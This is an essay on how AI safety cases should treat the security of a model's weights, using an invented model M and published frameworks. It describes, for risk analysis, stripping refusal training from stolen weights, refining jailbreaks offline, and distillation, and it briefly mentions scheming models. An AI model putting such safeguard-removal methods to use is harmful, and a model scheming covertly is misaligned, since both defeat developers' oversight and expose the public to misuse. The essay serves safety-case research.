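# Whether weight security should be an assumption or an argued claim in an AI safety case

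## Why a safety argument for a deployed model depends on its weights staying secure

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Firms in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries write safety cases for major decisions, such as whether to build or license a system, and a reviewer examines each one before the decision-makers act on it. Researchers, governments and AI companies have recently become interested in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

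A safety argument for a deployed model often relies on safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, staff who watch for abuse, and training that makes the model refuse. Most of these work only on people who access the model through its developer. Anyone who had copied the model could run it elsewhere without them. An argument based on safeguards therefore depends on nobody else having a copy, whether or not the developer says so. People who write and review safety cases have to decide whether the developer may take that for granted or must argue for it with separate evidence.

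### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown that their products were safe by following design rules. Critics objected that this did not push a firm to examine the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Critics of safety cases argue that they can give false assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

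A claim is a statement that the developer asserts as true in the safety case. The decision depends on the top claim, which is usually that the system is safe enough under some definition of "enough". In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the system is safe enough if the probability that it causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The developer supports the top claim with sub-claims, which can have sub-claims of their own. The lowest sub-claims rest on evidence, such as test results, reports by outside experts who attacked the system, and forecasts with documented methods.

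This layout lets a reviewer check at any step whether the statements below, if all true, would be enough to establish the statement above. If they would not, the developer must either argue for what is missing or declare it as an assumption.

### Model M

A simple invented case will serve from here on. A developer has trained a model, M, which without protective measures could give serious help to someone planning a biological attack or a large cyberattack. The developer keeps M on servers under its own control and offers it only through its own interface: people type into a website, or their software sends requests over the internet, and only M's answers come back. The top claim of the safety case is that this deployment keeps the risk of serious misuse of M below a threshold, T. It rests on two statements:

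1. **Safeguards:** the measures around M, and those trained into it, hold against users who try to get harmful help.
2. **The security premise:** nobody outside the developer's control obtains M's weights while the case is in force.

"Misuse of M" covers misuse of any copy of M, including a stolen one. A developer could limit the top claim to misuse through the interface, and a theft would then not make the claim false. But a board or regulator deciding whether to approve M's deployment wants to know whether M will lead to people being harmed, and the narrower claim answers only part of that question.

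### What a thief gets, and what stays behind

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they encode its core capabilities, according to the American research organisation RAND. The imaginary system in Buhl and colleagues' illustration has a trillion weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. To run a stolen copy, a thief also needs suitable chips and software that matches the model's design, but does not need to repeat the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

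When an ordinary user sends M a dangerous request, an input filter on the developer's servers checks it first and may block it. If the request gets through, M's refusal training makes it likely to decline. If M answers anyway, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The developer also keeps a log, and staff can close the user's account if they keep trying.

If a thief sends the same request to a stolen copy of M, it bypasses the filters, because they are separate programs on machines the thief has no reason to use. The developer has no record of the request and no account to close.

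Of the model's safeguards, only the refusal training is stolen with the weights, because it consists of changes to the weights themselves, and the thief can remove it. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a fairly small set of examples. Developers use it to make a model refuse, and anyone who holds the weights can use it to reverse the effect. Bengio and colleagues report research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled a model's safeguards. Their evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but a thief who can run a stolen model can retrain it in the same way. They conclude that stolen weights would carry similar risks, "potentially without any of the mitigations", and that the people holding them would lack a company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

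Some protection may survive the theft of the weights. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which this resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may reduce useful abilities. They add that how well such measures would withstand real attackers remains uncertain. A developer who relied on data filtering would also be moving towards a different argument, that M lacks the dangerous knowledge.

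The developer also cannot repair the damage after a theft. If users find a way around M's filters, the developer can tighten them for everyone the same day, but it cannot update a stolen copy, which may spread beyond the thief. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the possible redistribution of an unconstrained model at scale.

Theft also weakens the safeguards on the copy that the developer still controls. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models, and that these flaws are harder to find through a monitored interface. A stolen copy of M is identical to the deployed model, so the thief can try millions of phrasings on it unobserved and then use the ones that work on the public service. If the developer had tested M only against attackers who lacked the weights, the results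 would no longer show how well its safeguards withstand the attackers it faces.

A rough calculation shows how much the safety argument depends on weight security. Let *u* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe through the guarded interface, *p* the yearly probability that someone steals the weights, and *h* the probability that a stolen, unguarded copy leads to a catastrophe within the year. For small probabilities the total is roughly *u* + *p* × *h*, and the top claim requires that total to stay below T. Better filters reduce *u* but not *p* × *h*. Suppose T is one in ten million, as in Buhl and colleagues' illustration, and assume for the example that *h* is one in a hundred. Then *p* has to be below one in 100,000 even if the safeguards are perfect. If T were a thousand times higher, *p* would have to be below one per cent. The calculation understates the risk because it leaves out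 harm in later years, when the thief still has the copy.

### When the model is safe because it is not able

The argument for M is a safeguard argument, which holds that M is capable of serious harm but that measures around it or trained into it prevent that harm. An inability argument instead holds that a model is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities and the developer presents evaluations showing that the model does not reach any of them. If such an argument is right, someone who steals the weights gains little that matters for safety, because the model has no dangerous ability for safeguards to hold back.

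The weak point of an inability argument is the testing, because an evaluation records only what a model did with the prompts, tools and extra training its testers used. A thief who has the weights can fine-tune the model on specialist material, connect it to better tools, and continue for as long as the money lasts. Theft threatens the argument only if the thief can get more capability out of the model than the testers did.

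Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and from scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and for additional training that uses more than 10% of the computing power of the original run. The hypothetical model took 10²⁶ operations to train, so the training part of the margin begins at about 10²⁵ operations, a large undertaking for most criminals but a smaller one for a state. Once improvements have used up the margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. That rule works well for a model the developer can withdraw, but a stolen copy remains in use after the year is over, and new prompting methods continue to improve it.

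A developer can test in advance what a thief could do with a model's weights by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes itself. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that the fine-tuned versions did not reach its high capability thresholds. An inability argument based on such tests does not depend on the weights staying secure, because the tests already assume the attacker has them. However, a well-funded attacker may put more effort into fine-tuning than the developer did and reach capabilities that the tests missed.

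The inability argument also stops holding as models improve. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers turn to safeguard arguments for their most capable models, which are also the ones a thief has most reason to steal.

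### The public record on weight theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. A brief search of the news in December 2026 found no confirmed theft from a frontier developer since then. This is evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and posted it online, because people would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against a secret theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place, an intelligence service would have good reason to hide its copy, and a company that discovers the loss may prefer not to announce it.

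Current defences also provide limited assurance. Bengio and colleagues report that security varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and breaches short of weight theft at leading companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

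The closest thing to a weight theft in recent news happened at Fireworks AI, which hosts models for more than 10,000 business customers. In November 2026, the company gave details of two break-ins from the month before. In the first, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. According to a company statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet DoNews, listed a few customers' unfinished model weights among the exposed data and described attackers who mainly aimed to steal access tokens and resell the use of other people's models.

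The intruders reached weights of some kind, apparently while looking for something else, though this does not amount to the theft of a frontier model. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that in the later break-in, they attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines and used it to reach the company's development systems. If M's developer rents servers, the security premise covers the server provider's security as well as the developer's own.

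Much of what officials and the press call model theft is actually distillation, in which a company sends a model large numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers. A White House memorandum from April 2026, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American frontier models in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. In September, three US security agencies attributed such campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

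Distillation transfers some of M's abilities to another model, whose safeguards someone else chooses. M's weights never leave the servers, so the security premise remains true. Because the requests used for distillation pass through M's interface, where filters and monitoring can act on them, M's safety case should address distillation in its argument about safeguards, even if the weights are perfectly secure.

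## The difference between context, an assumption and an argued claim

M's developer could put the sentence "nobody outside the developer's control obtains M's weights while the case is in force" into its safety case as context in a description of the deployment, as an assumption, or as a claim argued from evidence. The wording may stay the same, but the choice determines whether the developer has to support the sentence and how far a reader who doubts that sentence can rely on the top claim.

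Engineers commonly draw safety cases in one of two notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). GSN has separate symbols for context, assumptions and claims, which makes the difference easier to see.

### The symbols of GSN

Researchers at the University of York devised GSN in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for people who work in system safety, now maintains the standard. Version 3, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), is the latest version listed on SCSC's web page *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard*.

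An argument in GSN is a diagram of shapes and arrows. SCSC defines five shapes that matter for the security premise:

- **Goal:** a rectangle that "presents a claim forming part of the argument".
- **Undeveloped goal:** a rectangle with a hollow diamond at its foot, for "a claim which is intentionally left undeveloped in the argument".
- **Solution:** a circle with "a reference to an evidence item", such as a test report. A solution makes no claim of its own, so authors write it as a noun phrase.
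- **Context:** a box with rounded ends that presents "a contextual artefact", which can be either a reference to information kept elsewhere or a statement.
- **Assumption:** an oval with the letter A beside it, for "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

GSN also uses a parallelogram for a strategy, which describes how a group of sub-claims supports the claim above them. It uses an oval marked J for a justification, which gives the author's reasons for including a claim or choosing a strategy.

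The arrows come in two kinds. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by". An author who draws solid-headed arrows from goal G1 to goals G2 and G3 asserts that G1 is true if G2 and G3 both are. An arrow with a hollow head means "in the context of", and links a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. In the core notation no arrow may start from an assumption, so an author cannot attach evidence to one.

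An assumption can still be false. SCSC describes it as a statement the author asserts as true and therefore does not support with further argument. It adds that a claim is valid only if its assumptions are valid. The author draws an oval to show that the case relies on the statement without supporting it.

Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to. If M's developer attaches the security premise to the top goal as an assumption, it covers the lower goal about the input filter, the goal about the filter's performance against skilled attackers, and the solution that cites the test report. If the developer attaches it to a strategy instead, it covers only the part of the argument that follows from that strategy. Justifications, by contrast, apply only to the element they are attached to.

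SCSC also has a rule that nothing in the supporting argument should contradict or undermine the link between a goal and its context. Suppose a context statement at the top of M's case describes M as running only on the developer's own servers, but a later goal depends on a cloud company running extra copies at busy times. A reviewer can object to this contradiction without knowing how well either company guards the weights.

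### A load-bearing statement in a context box

In one example from SCSC's guidance on common errors, a goal states that a system fails less than once in a million years, and the author wrongly attaches the system's fault tree as context. A fault tree shows which combinations of smaller failures would bring the whole system down. It is the evidence for the failure rate, so it belongs in a solution.

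In the other example, the context box contains the statement "System has no common mode failures". A common mode failure is a single event that disables several components at once. Suppose the system has two channels and fails only if both fail in the same year. Each channel has a one in 2,000 chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in four million, well within the claimed limit. Now suppose both channels draw power from one supply, which has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a year. The system's failure rate is then at least a hundred times the claimed limit. The claim therefore depends on the channels having no shared weakness, but a reader who treats the context box as background has no reason to look for one.

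SCSC recommends recording the statement that the system has no common mode failures as an assumption rather than as context. The author does not have to show that the statement is true.

M's developer could make either mistake. It might attach a document called "Weight Security Policy" to the top goal as context, hoping readers will conclude that the weights are safe. It would then be using the policy as evidence, and the evidence would be weak because a policy describes what staff should do. Or the developer might write "M's weights are held securely" in a context box. Like the statement about common mode failures, this can be false, and if it is, the argument from M's safeguards no longer supports the top claim.

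Context should still be used here to define what the premise means. For example, it should specify whether "outside the developer's control" includes an engineer at a cloud company who can log in to the servers, and whether the case remains in force after the developer withdraws M from sale. SCSC warns that words such as "appropriate", "effective" and "normal" are essentially meaningless in a claim unless a context element gives them a precise and verifiable meaning. "Securely" also needs to be defined this way.

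### Three readings of one context element

SCSC's guidance assumes that authors and readers agree about what a context element does. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, found that they had good reason not to. He studied Version 1 of the standard and the doctoral thesis by Tim Kelly that contains one of the first specifications of GSN. One of his examples is a goal that reads "Control System is acceptably safe to operate", with a context element that reads "Control System Definition". He considers three things the author might mean by it:

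- **The system in operation matches the definition in the document.** This can be true or false. If the operators have modified the system since someone wrote the document, it is false, and the argument may be about a system that no longer exists. Someone has to check it.
- **This is the system the argument is about.** Here the author is only identifying the subject. The identification may be unclear, but it cannot be false, so there is nothing to verify.
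- **Here is a document with more details.** The effect of this on the argument is impossible to determine, because a reader could look up anything in the document and rely on it.

SCSC's guidance appears to exclude the first meaning, since it says context must not contain information that supports a claim. But Graydon found a prominent proposal that used context that way. In a 2011 paper on safety arguments, Hawkins and colleagues treated attaching a hazard list as asserting that the list was complete and correct.

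The disagreement matters when several people share a review. In Graydon's example, one reviewer sees a hazard list given as context, reads it as an explanation of the term "hazard list", and finds nothing to check. A colleague reviewing a lower part of the argument reads the same element as an assertion that the list is complete, and believes the first reviewer has confirmed it. Neither checks that the list is complete, so the system may go into service with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed.

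The same thing could easily happen with M. A context element might refer to a 40-page deployment description that states, in one sentence, that only the developer holds the weights. The reviewer of the top goal might treat the document as identifying the deployment, while the reviewer of the filter tests finds the sentence, relies on it, and goes on to the test results.

Graydon's solution is to restrict context to definitions. Each context element would take the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its meaning. The definition would apply to the element the author attaches it to and to everything that supports that element within the same part of the case. An author could not give one term two meanings in the same place or define terms circularly, and should avoid definitions that depart misleadingly from a word's ordinary meaning. Readers would judge the argument as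 if Y stood wherever X appears.

This substitution is a good test of M's case. Suppose the developer writes "Deployment : M running on the developer's servers while nobody else holds its weights". The top claim, "the deployment of M keeps the risk of serious misuse below T", then becomes "M running on the developer's servers while nobody else holds its weights keeps the risk of serious misuse below T". The original claim already included this condition, but few readers would have noticed it. A developer who wants to claim more than this has to state the premise elsewhere, as a goal or an assumption. Graydon made a similar change when he revised a published argument about an insulin pump. He moved the completeness of the hazard list from a context element to a separate goal that needs support.

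He supports the change with close reading and invented examples. He does not document a review that failed for this reason, and he acknowledges that very few published examples of context exist. SCSC did not adopt his restriction in Version 3, seven years later. A context element can still be a reference or a statement, and SCSC writes that a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure". A reader therefore cannot tell from the shape of the box whether anyone needs to check its contents.

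### Side-claims and out-of-scope claims in CAE

CAE has only claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. As Graydon notes, it has no context element, so a condition that an argument needs has to appear as a claim.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE because its diagrams are simpler than GSN's. The template is for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It breaks the risk down into the main ways the model could help an attacker and argues that none of them poses an unacceptable risk. This works only if the list is complete, so the template attaches a side-claim to the argument step stating that it is. The template also argues that a model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities because it failed a set of test tasks, with a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world well enough.

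In M's safety case, the premise that M's weights are secure would be a side-claim on the step from "the safeguards hold against users" to "the risk of serious misuse of M is below T".

Goemans and colleagues call their side-claims assumptions, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) would still require the author to support them. Their paper, *Assurance 2.0*, proposes a stricter way of writing safety cases in the CAE style. It holds that a side-claim, though sometimes called an assumption, is logically just like any other sub-claim and needs evidence. Their example is a claim that a software testing process is sound, which has three sub-claims: the method for judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the testers tested the actual software. The side-claim is that nothing else could make the process unsound, and the author has to support it with something like a hazard analysis.

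Engineers mean different things by "assumption". A GSN author who draws an assumption as an oval is telling the reader that no support will follow, but a reader trained in Bloomfield and Rushby's approach may expect evidence for it. M's developer and its reviewers should agree on a meaning before they argue about whether an assumption is acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive eventually, which means that the conclusion must be true if the sub-claims and side-claims are. An author who cannot yet achieve this can insert a side-claim worded "something missing here" and leave it without evidence, as a constant reminder of the gap. They also note that some statements make no sense unless another claim is true. For example, *x*/*y* has no meaning if *y* is zero, so an author might establish once that *y* is not zero and rely on that in many places. The developer relies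 on the security premise in a similar way whenever it argues that filters, account bans or monitoring limit what people can do with M.

Goemans and colleagues also use out-of-scope claims to show where their template would fit in a full safety case. A full case would claim that the system is safe to deploy, all things considered. That claim would rest on claims about cyber risk, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and about loss of control, and on a claim that this list of risks is adequate. The template develops only the claim about cyber risk, but its diagram includes the others so that readers can see what else a full case would have to establish.

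M's developer could mark the security premise as out of scope in the same way. That label would suit a document meant to cover only the safeguards, but it would be a poor fit if the top claim covered all serious misuse of M, because that claim needs the premise. In that case, the developer could limit the top claim to what the document supports, or point to another document that argues for the premise. GSN has its own symbols for such references.

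### Assumption as a flag on a claim

The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), a data format published by the software standards organisation Object Management Group (OMG), shows the relationship between assuming something and arguing for it most clearly. It defines a common structure for safety cases and similar arguments, so that people can exchange them between software tools and translate them between notations.

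A claim in SACM is a statement that can be true or false. Each claim has a flag that records its status, and four of the possible values concern support:

- **Asserted:** the default. OMG expects the author to provide a supporting argument.
- **Needs support:** the author has yet to provide further argument.
- **Assumed:** the author declares the claim to be true instead of supporting it.
- **Axiomatic:** the author declares the claim to be true by its nature, so that no further argument is necessary.

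Of the remaining two values, one marks a claim that counter-evidence has defeated, and the other marks a claim that takes its status from a claim elsewhere in the case. These definitions come from version 2.2. The web page for OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the latest formal version, and a beta of version 2.4 from September 2026. An open proposal in OMG's issue tracker would remove the last two values from the list in 2.4, on the grounds that they are separate ideas. Text in the tracker leaves the definition of an assumption unchanged.

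SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* translates a GSN goal into a SACM claim flagged "asserted", an undeveloped goal into one flagged "needs support", and an assumption into one flagged "assumed". SACM has no separate type of object for assumptions, so the formal difference between assuming that M's weights are secure and arguing for it is only in what the developer declares about the claim's support. The claim's content is the same either way, and so is the harm that would follow if it were false. Calling weight security an assumption does not tell the reader how likely it is to hold.

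GSN context has no single equivalent in SACM. A context element that refers to a document becomes a reference and makes no claim. *GSN Metamodel Specification* (SCSC, 2021) translates a context element that is a statement into an axiomatic claim, and gives the example "The contractors for this project are BTR construction", which nobody needs to argue about. But if a developer put "M's weights are held securely" in a context box, that would become an axiomatic claim too. It would be marked as needing no argument, which is a stronger declaration than "assumed", even though its truth depends on how well the developer protects the weights from theft.

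SCSC's translation code differs from its written description. The code doesn't set the flag when it translates a context statement, so the resulting claim would keep the default value, "asserted". A reviewer who opened the translated file would find an ordinary claim with no support under it, which would at least draw attention to the gap, though only by accident.

SACM also lets an author make claim B a precondition of claim A, so that A holds only where B is true, and still support B with evidence. M's developer could therefore present weight security as a condition of the deployment's safety and also argue for it. A statement's role in an argument is a separate choice from how it is supported, although GSN's core symbols tend to combine the two.

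### Model M's security premise in each form

Let *S* be the statement that M's safeguards hold, *W* the security premise, and *R* the top claim that the risk of serious misuse is below T. The central step in M's case is that if *S* and *W* are both true, then *R* is true. If the developer has good evidence for *S*, how much the case establishes depends on how the developer treats *W*.

If the developer makes *W* part of the definition of "deployment" in a context element, the developer is not claiming anything about whether someone will steal the weights. A reader may ask for a clearer definition or check whether the case uses the word consistently, but cannot sensibly ask for proof of a definition. The case establishes *R* only for a world in which *W* holds. After a theft, the argument would still be correct about the deployment it defines, but the actual deployment would no longer fit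 that definition.

If the developer declares *W* as an assumption, it asserts that nobody will obtain the weights and acknowledges that it offers no support for this. The case then establishes the conditional claim "if *W*, then *R*". A reader may ask for the assumption to be worded exactly, or refuse to accept it. Suppose that, after studying the evidence on safeguards, a reviewer is 95% confident that *R* is true if the weights stay secure. If the reviewer is also 80% confident that they will stay secure, confidence in *R* should be at least 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. The case provides evidence for the 95% figure, but the reviewer has to estimate the 80% figure without its help.

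An undeveloped goal contains the same words, but it is one of the reasons for the top claim, and its diamond shows that the argument supporting it is missing. A reader may ask for that argument before relying on *R*. If a board approves M in the meantime, it is treating *W* as an assumption, even though the diagram shows *W* as a goal.

To argue for *W*, the developer needs sub-claims and evidence. The sub-claims might be that the developer knows every place where the weights are stored, that outside attackers cannot copy them from any of those places, and that no single employee or supplier can take them out. The evidence might include an inventory of copies, a report from hired attackers who tried to steal the weights, and records of who has had access. A reader may challenge any item of evidence or ask whether the sub-claims are enough to establish *W*. If the argument survives, *R* no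 longer depends on an unsupported *W*, but it may still depend on assumptions lower in the argument, such as how much money an attacker would spend.

The evidence might also not fully support the claim. No test can show that theft is impossible, so the developer would probably argue that its yearly probability is below a stated figure. The tests might support that figure only for criminal groups. When evidence does not cover a claim and the author cannot find more, SCSC advises rewording the claim to fit the evidence, then working up the argument to see which higher claims have to change. *W* might become "the yearly probability that a criminal group obtains M's weights is below *p*". The developer would then have to restrict the top claim to match, or add an assumption that no state will steal the weights.

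The table compares these forms with the two from CAE.

| Form of the premise | What the developer asserts | What a reader may demand | Is the top claim conditional on weight security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSN context, as a definition | What "deployment" means | A clear definition and consistent use | Yes, but the condition is easy to miss |
| GSN assumption | The weights will stay secure, and the case offers no support for this | Exact wording, and the chance to reject it | Yes, openly |
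| GSN undeveloped goal | The weights will stay secure, but the argument for this is missing | The missing argument | Yes, until the developer supplies it |
| GSN goal with sub-claims and solutions | The weights will stay secure, and the evidence is enough to show it | Better evidence, or answers to objections at any step | No, if the argument holds, though assumptions may remain lower down |
| CAE side-claim | The step from safeguards to low risk works because the weights will stay secure | Evidence, under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules | Yes, unless the side-claim has adequate support |
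| CAE out-of-scope claim | A full case would need weight security, but this document does not argue for it | A narrower top claim, or the document that contains the argument | Yes, if the top claim covers stolen copies |

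## How published AI safety cases and developers' reports treat weight security

Most published AI safety cases are sketches that researchers wrote for hypothetical models. Companies with real models publish risk and security reports, usually in ordinary prose without symbols to mark context or assumptions. Readers have to infer whether a company treats weight security as context, an assumption or an argued claim from how it uses the premise, particularly what evidence it gives and which attackers it considers.

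### A misuse case for an imaginary developer

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a case much like M's. Their imaginary developer has an AI assistant that could, without safeguards, give meaningful help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer offers it through its own interface, trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters what goes in and out, checks users' identities and bans accounts. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise a given class of risk above a threshold, T. Three claims support it:

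- **C1:** The assistant can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk through that pathway stays below T.
- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the deployment lasts.

C2 is a conditional claim, and C3 is the claim that its condition holds. Clymer and colleagues give two items of evidence for C3 and 17 for C2's sub-claims, on matters such as how the developer pays the people who attack its safeguards.

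The first item refers to the developer's procedures for testing the safeguards before and after deployment and correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. These would help if users discovered a new jailbreak, but they don't cover where the developer stores the weights or who can copy them. The second item is a judgement that no outside actor seems likely to be "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". Clymer and colleagues label this evidence, but they cite no security test or threat assessment for it. In GSN, it would belong in an oval, as an assumption.

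It is also unclear whether C3 covers theft. If someone copies the weights, the deployed assistant's filters keep running, so C3 remains literally true while other people misuse the copy. To support C0, the developer would need either a broader C3, such as "no version of the assistant is available without the safeguards", or a separate security premise.

Clymer and colleagues aim to show how a developer can turn tests of its safeguards into an estimate of risk, and they restrict the paper to safeguards on an interface. The thin support for C3 matters little for that purpose, but a developer that used the same structure for a real model would have to support C3 more fully.

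### Whether a leak to novices escapes the threat model

The case covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice is unlikely to break into a frontier developer. A state might, but if it kept the stolen weights to itself, the theft would fall outside the case under C1, the claim that the assistant adds significant risk only through novices. Excluding it is consistent, provided the experts who support C1 have considered what a state could do with the model without safeguards.

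The exclusion fails if the weights leak. A criminal group could steal them and post them online, and a novice could then download a version without the refusal training. That novice would be the kind of person C1 describes, following the same pathway, and any resulting harm would count towards T.

The risk model in the paper shows how much difference a leak would make. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a novice succeeds after spending time *t* with an unguarded assistant, and *G*(*t*) the same probability with the guarded one. A novice makes *Q* requests per day when nothing gets in the way, and needs an extra *E*(*r*) days to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues then set

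*G*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *F*(*r*/*Q*).

In other words, safeguards delay the novice but don't change how useful the answers are. A novice who needs 200 answers and can ask for ten a day would need 20 days with an unguarded assistant. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. With a leaked copy, the novice only has to find the model and get it running instead of evading safeguards. If that takes three days, the total is 23 days.

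The developer combines these curves with an estimate of how long novices would keep trying. If few would continue for 80 days but many would continue for 23, a leak sharply increases the expected harm. It brings the risk close to that of the assistant without safeguards, which the paper assumes is high.

The $30,000 limit does not rule this out. If renting enough chips to run the model costs $40 an hour, the novice can afford 750 hours, or 31 days of continuous use. Clymer and colleagues count anything over two weeks as a misuse attempt. Someone else might also host the model and charge novices much less.

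The paper already allows for novices who rely on other people's skill. The developer it describes buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and the attackers it describes search the internet for jailbreaks that others have shared. Clymer and colleagues note that the people who find and share jailbreaks may not be the ones who misuse them. Similarly, the people who steal a model's weights may not be the ones who misuse the model.

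They also simulate a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, suddenly making the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to pass T, and the developer can restrict access to the assistant before then. A leak could produce a similar rise in risk, but restricting access would not affect the leaked copies. Limiting the case to novices narrows who might do the harm, but C3 still has to cover everyone who might steal the weights, including states and the developer's own staff.

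### Cases about inability and scheming

The template by Goemans and colleagues is for an inability argument, so most of it would still hold if the model's weights were stolen. They leave the deployment context, including whether people use the model through an interface or can download it, to a full safety case. They point out that nobody can effectively take an open-source system offline once others have copied it, so its safety case may need more foresight about future risks. Nobody can effectively take a stolen model offline either, and its developer did not plan for others to have copies.

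One branch of the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues depends on the weights staying secure, because it relies on monitoring and responses that would not extend to a stolen copy. They divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which a developer can test for, and new kinds of attack, which it may be unable to foresee. For the new kinds, they propose that the developer monitor the system and its downstream use, revise the safety case if it finds new risks, and show that it would respond effectively.

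The template is now mainly of historical interest for the strongest models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of a report by the AI company Anthropic, pre-release tests of its model Mythos 5 found a meaningful leap in offensive cyber capability. Anthropic held the model back from general release. A developer in that position would need a safeguard argument.

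Balesni and colleagues (2024) discuss safety cases for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues its own goals. They list protection from tampering and theft as a requirement and refer readers elsewhere for the evidence.

### Security as a separate requirement

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to technical AGI safety presents security measures alongside its argument about misuse. The September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework made a similar division. It recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, based on a RAND scale, and handled the safety case for deployment separately. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required both misuse safeguards and security controls of a set standard before the company released a model with what it called High capability.

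Under this arrangement weight security is more than an assumption, because the company has to meet a standard. But a standard is designed to stop certain attackers, and the deployment case may depend on keeping out others, so somebody has to compare the two. If M's developer met a standard designed to stop criminals, and the top claim covered harm from copies that a state had stolen and leaked, the company could satisfy both requirements without showing that its security would stop a state.

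### The attackers that Anthropic excludes

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It includes a deployment standard against misuse through the company's products and a security standard against theft of the weights. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution and had not established that Opus 4 needed it.

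Anthropic states that its ASL-3 deployment standard depends on its security standard, because someone who stole the weights could bypass its monitoring and safeguards and have the long, repeated exchanges with the model that it considers central to the threat. In a companion report on the deployment safeguards, Anthropic lists its measures against misuse and refers readers to the ASL-3 report for more on how it implemented the two standards. Someone who read only the companion report would see the premise that the weights are secure without the support for it.

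The security standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic divides the attackers as follows:

- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, insiders without access to systems that process the weights, and state-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted methods.
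- **Out of scope:** state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

For the states and the ten groups, Anthropic's reason is that it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is an inability argument about particular thieves, who could already do whatever the model would help them do. It may be sound for a state that keeps the weights to itself, but it does not cover a state that loses control of its copy or passes it on to less skilled people.

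This reason does not apply to the insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. The definition does not require weapons expertise. An engineer with that access might know no biology, and could be among the people the model would help most.

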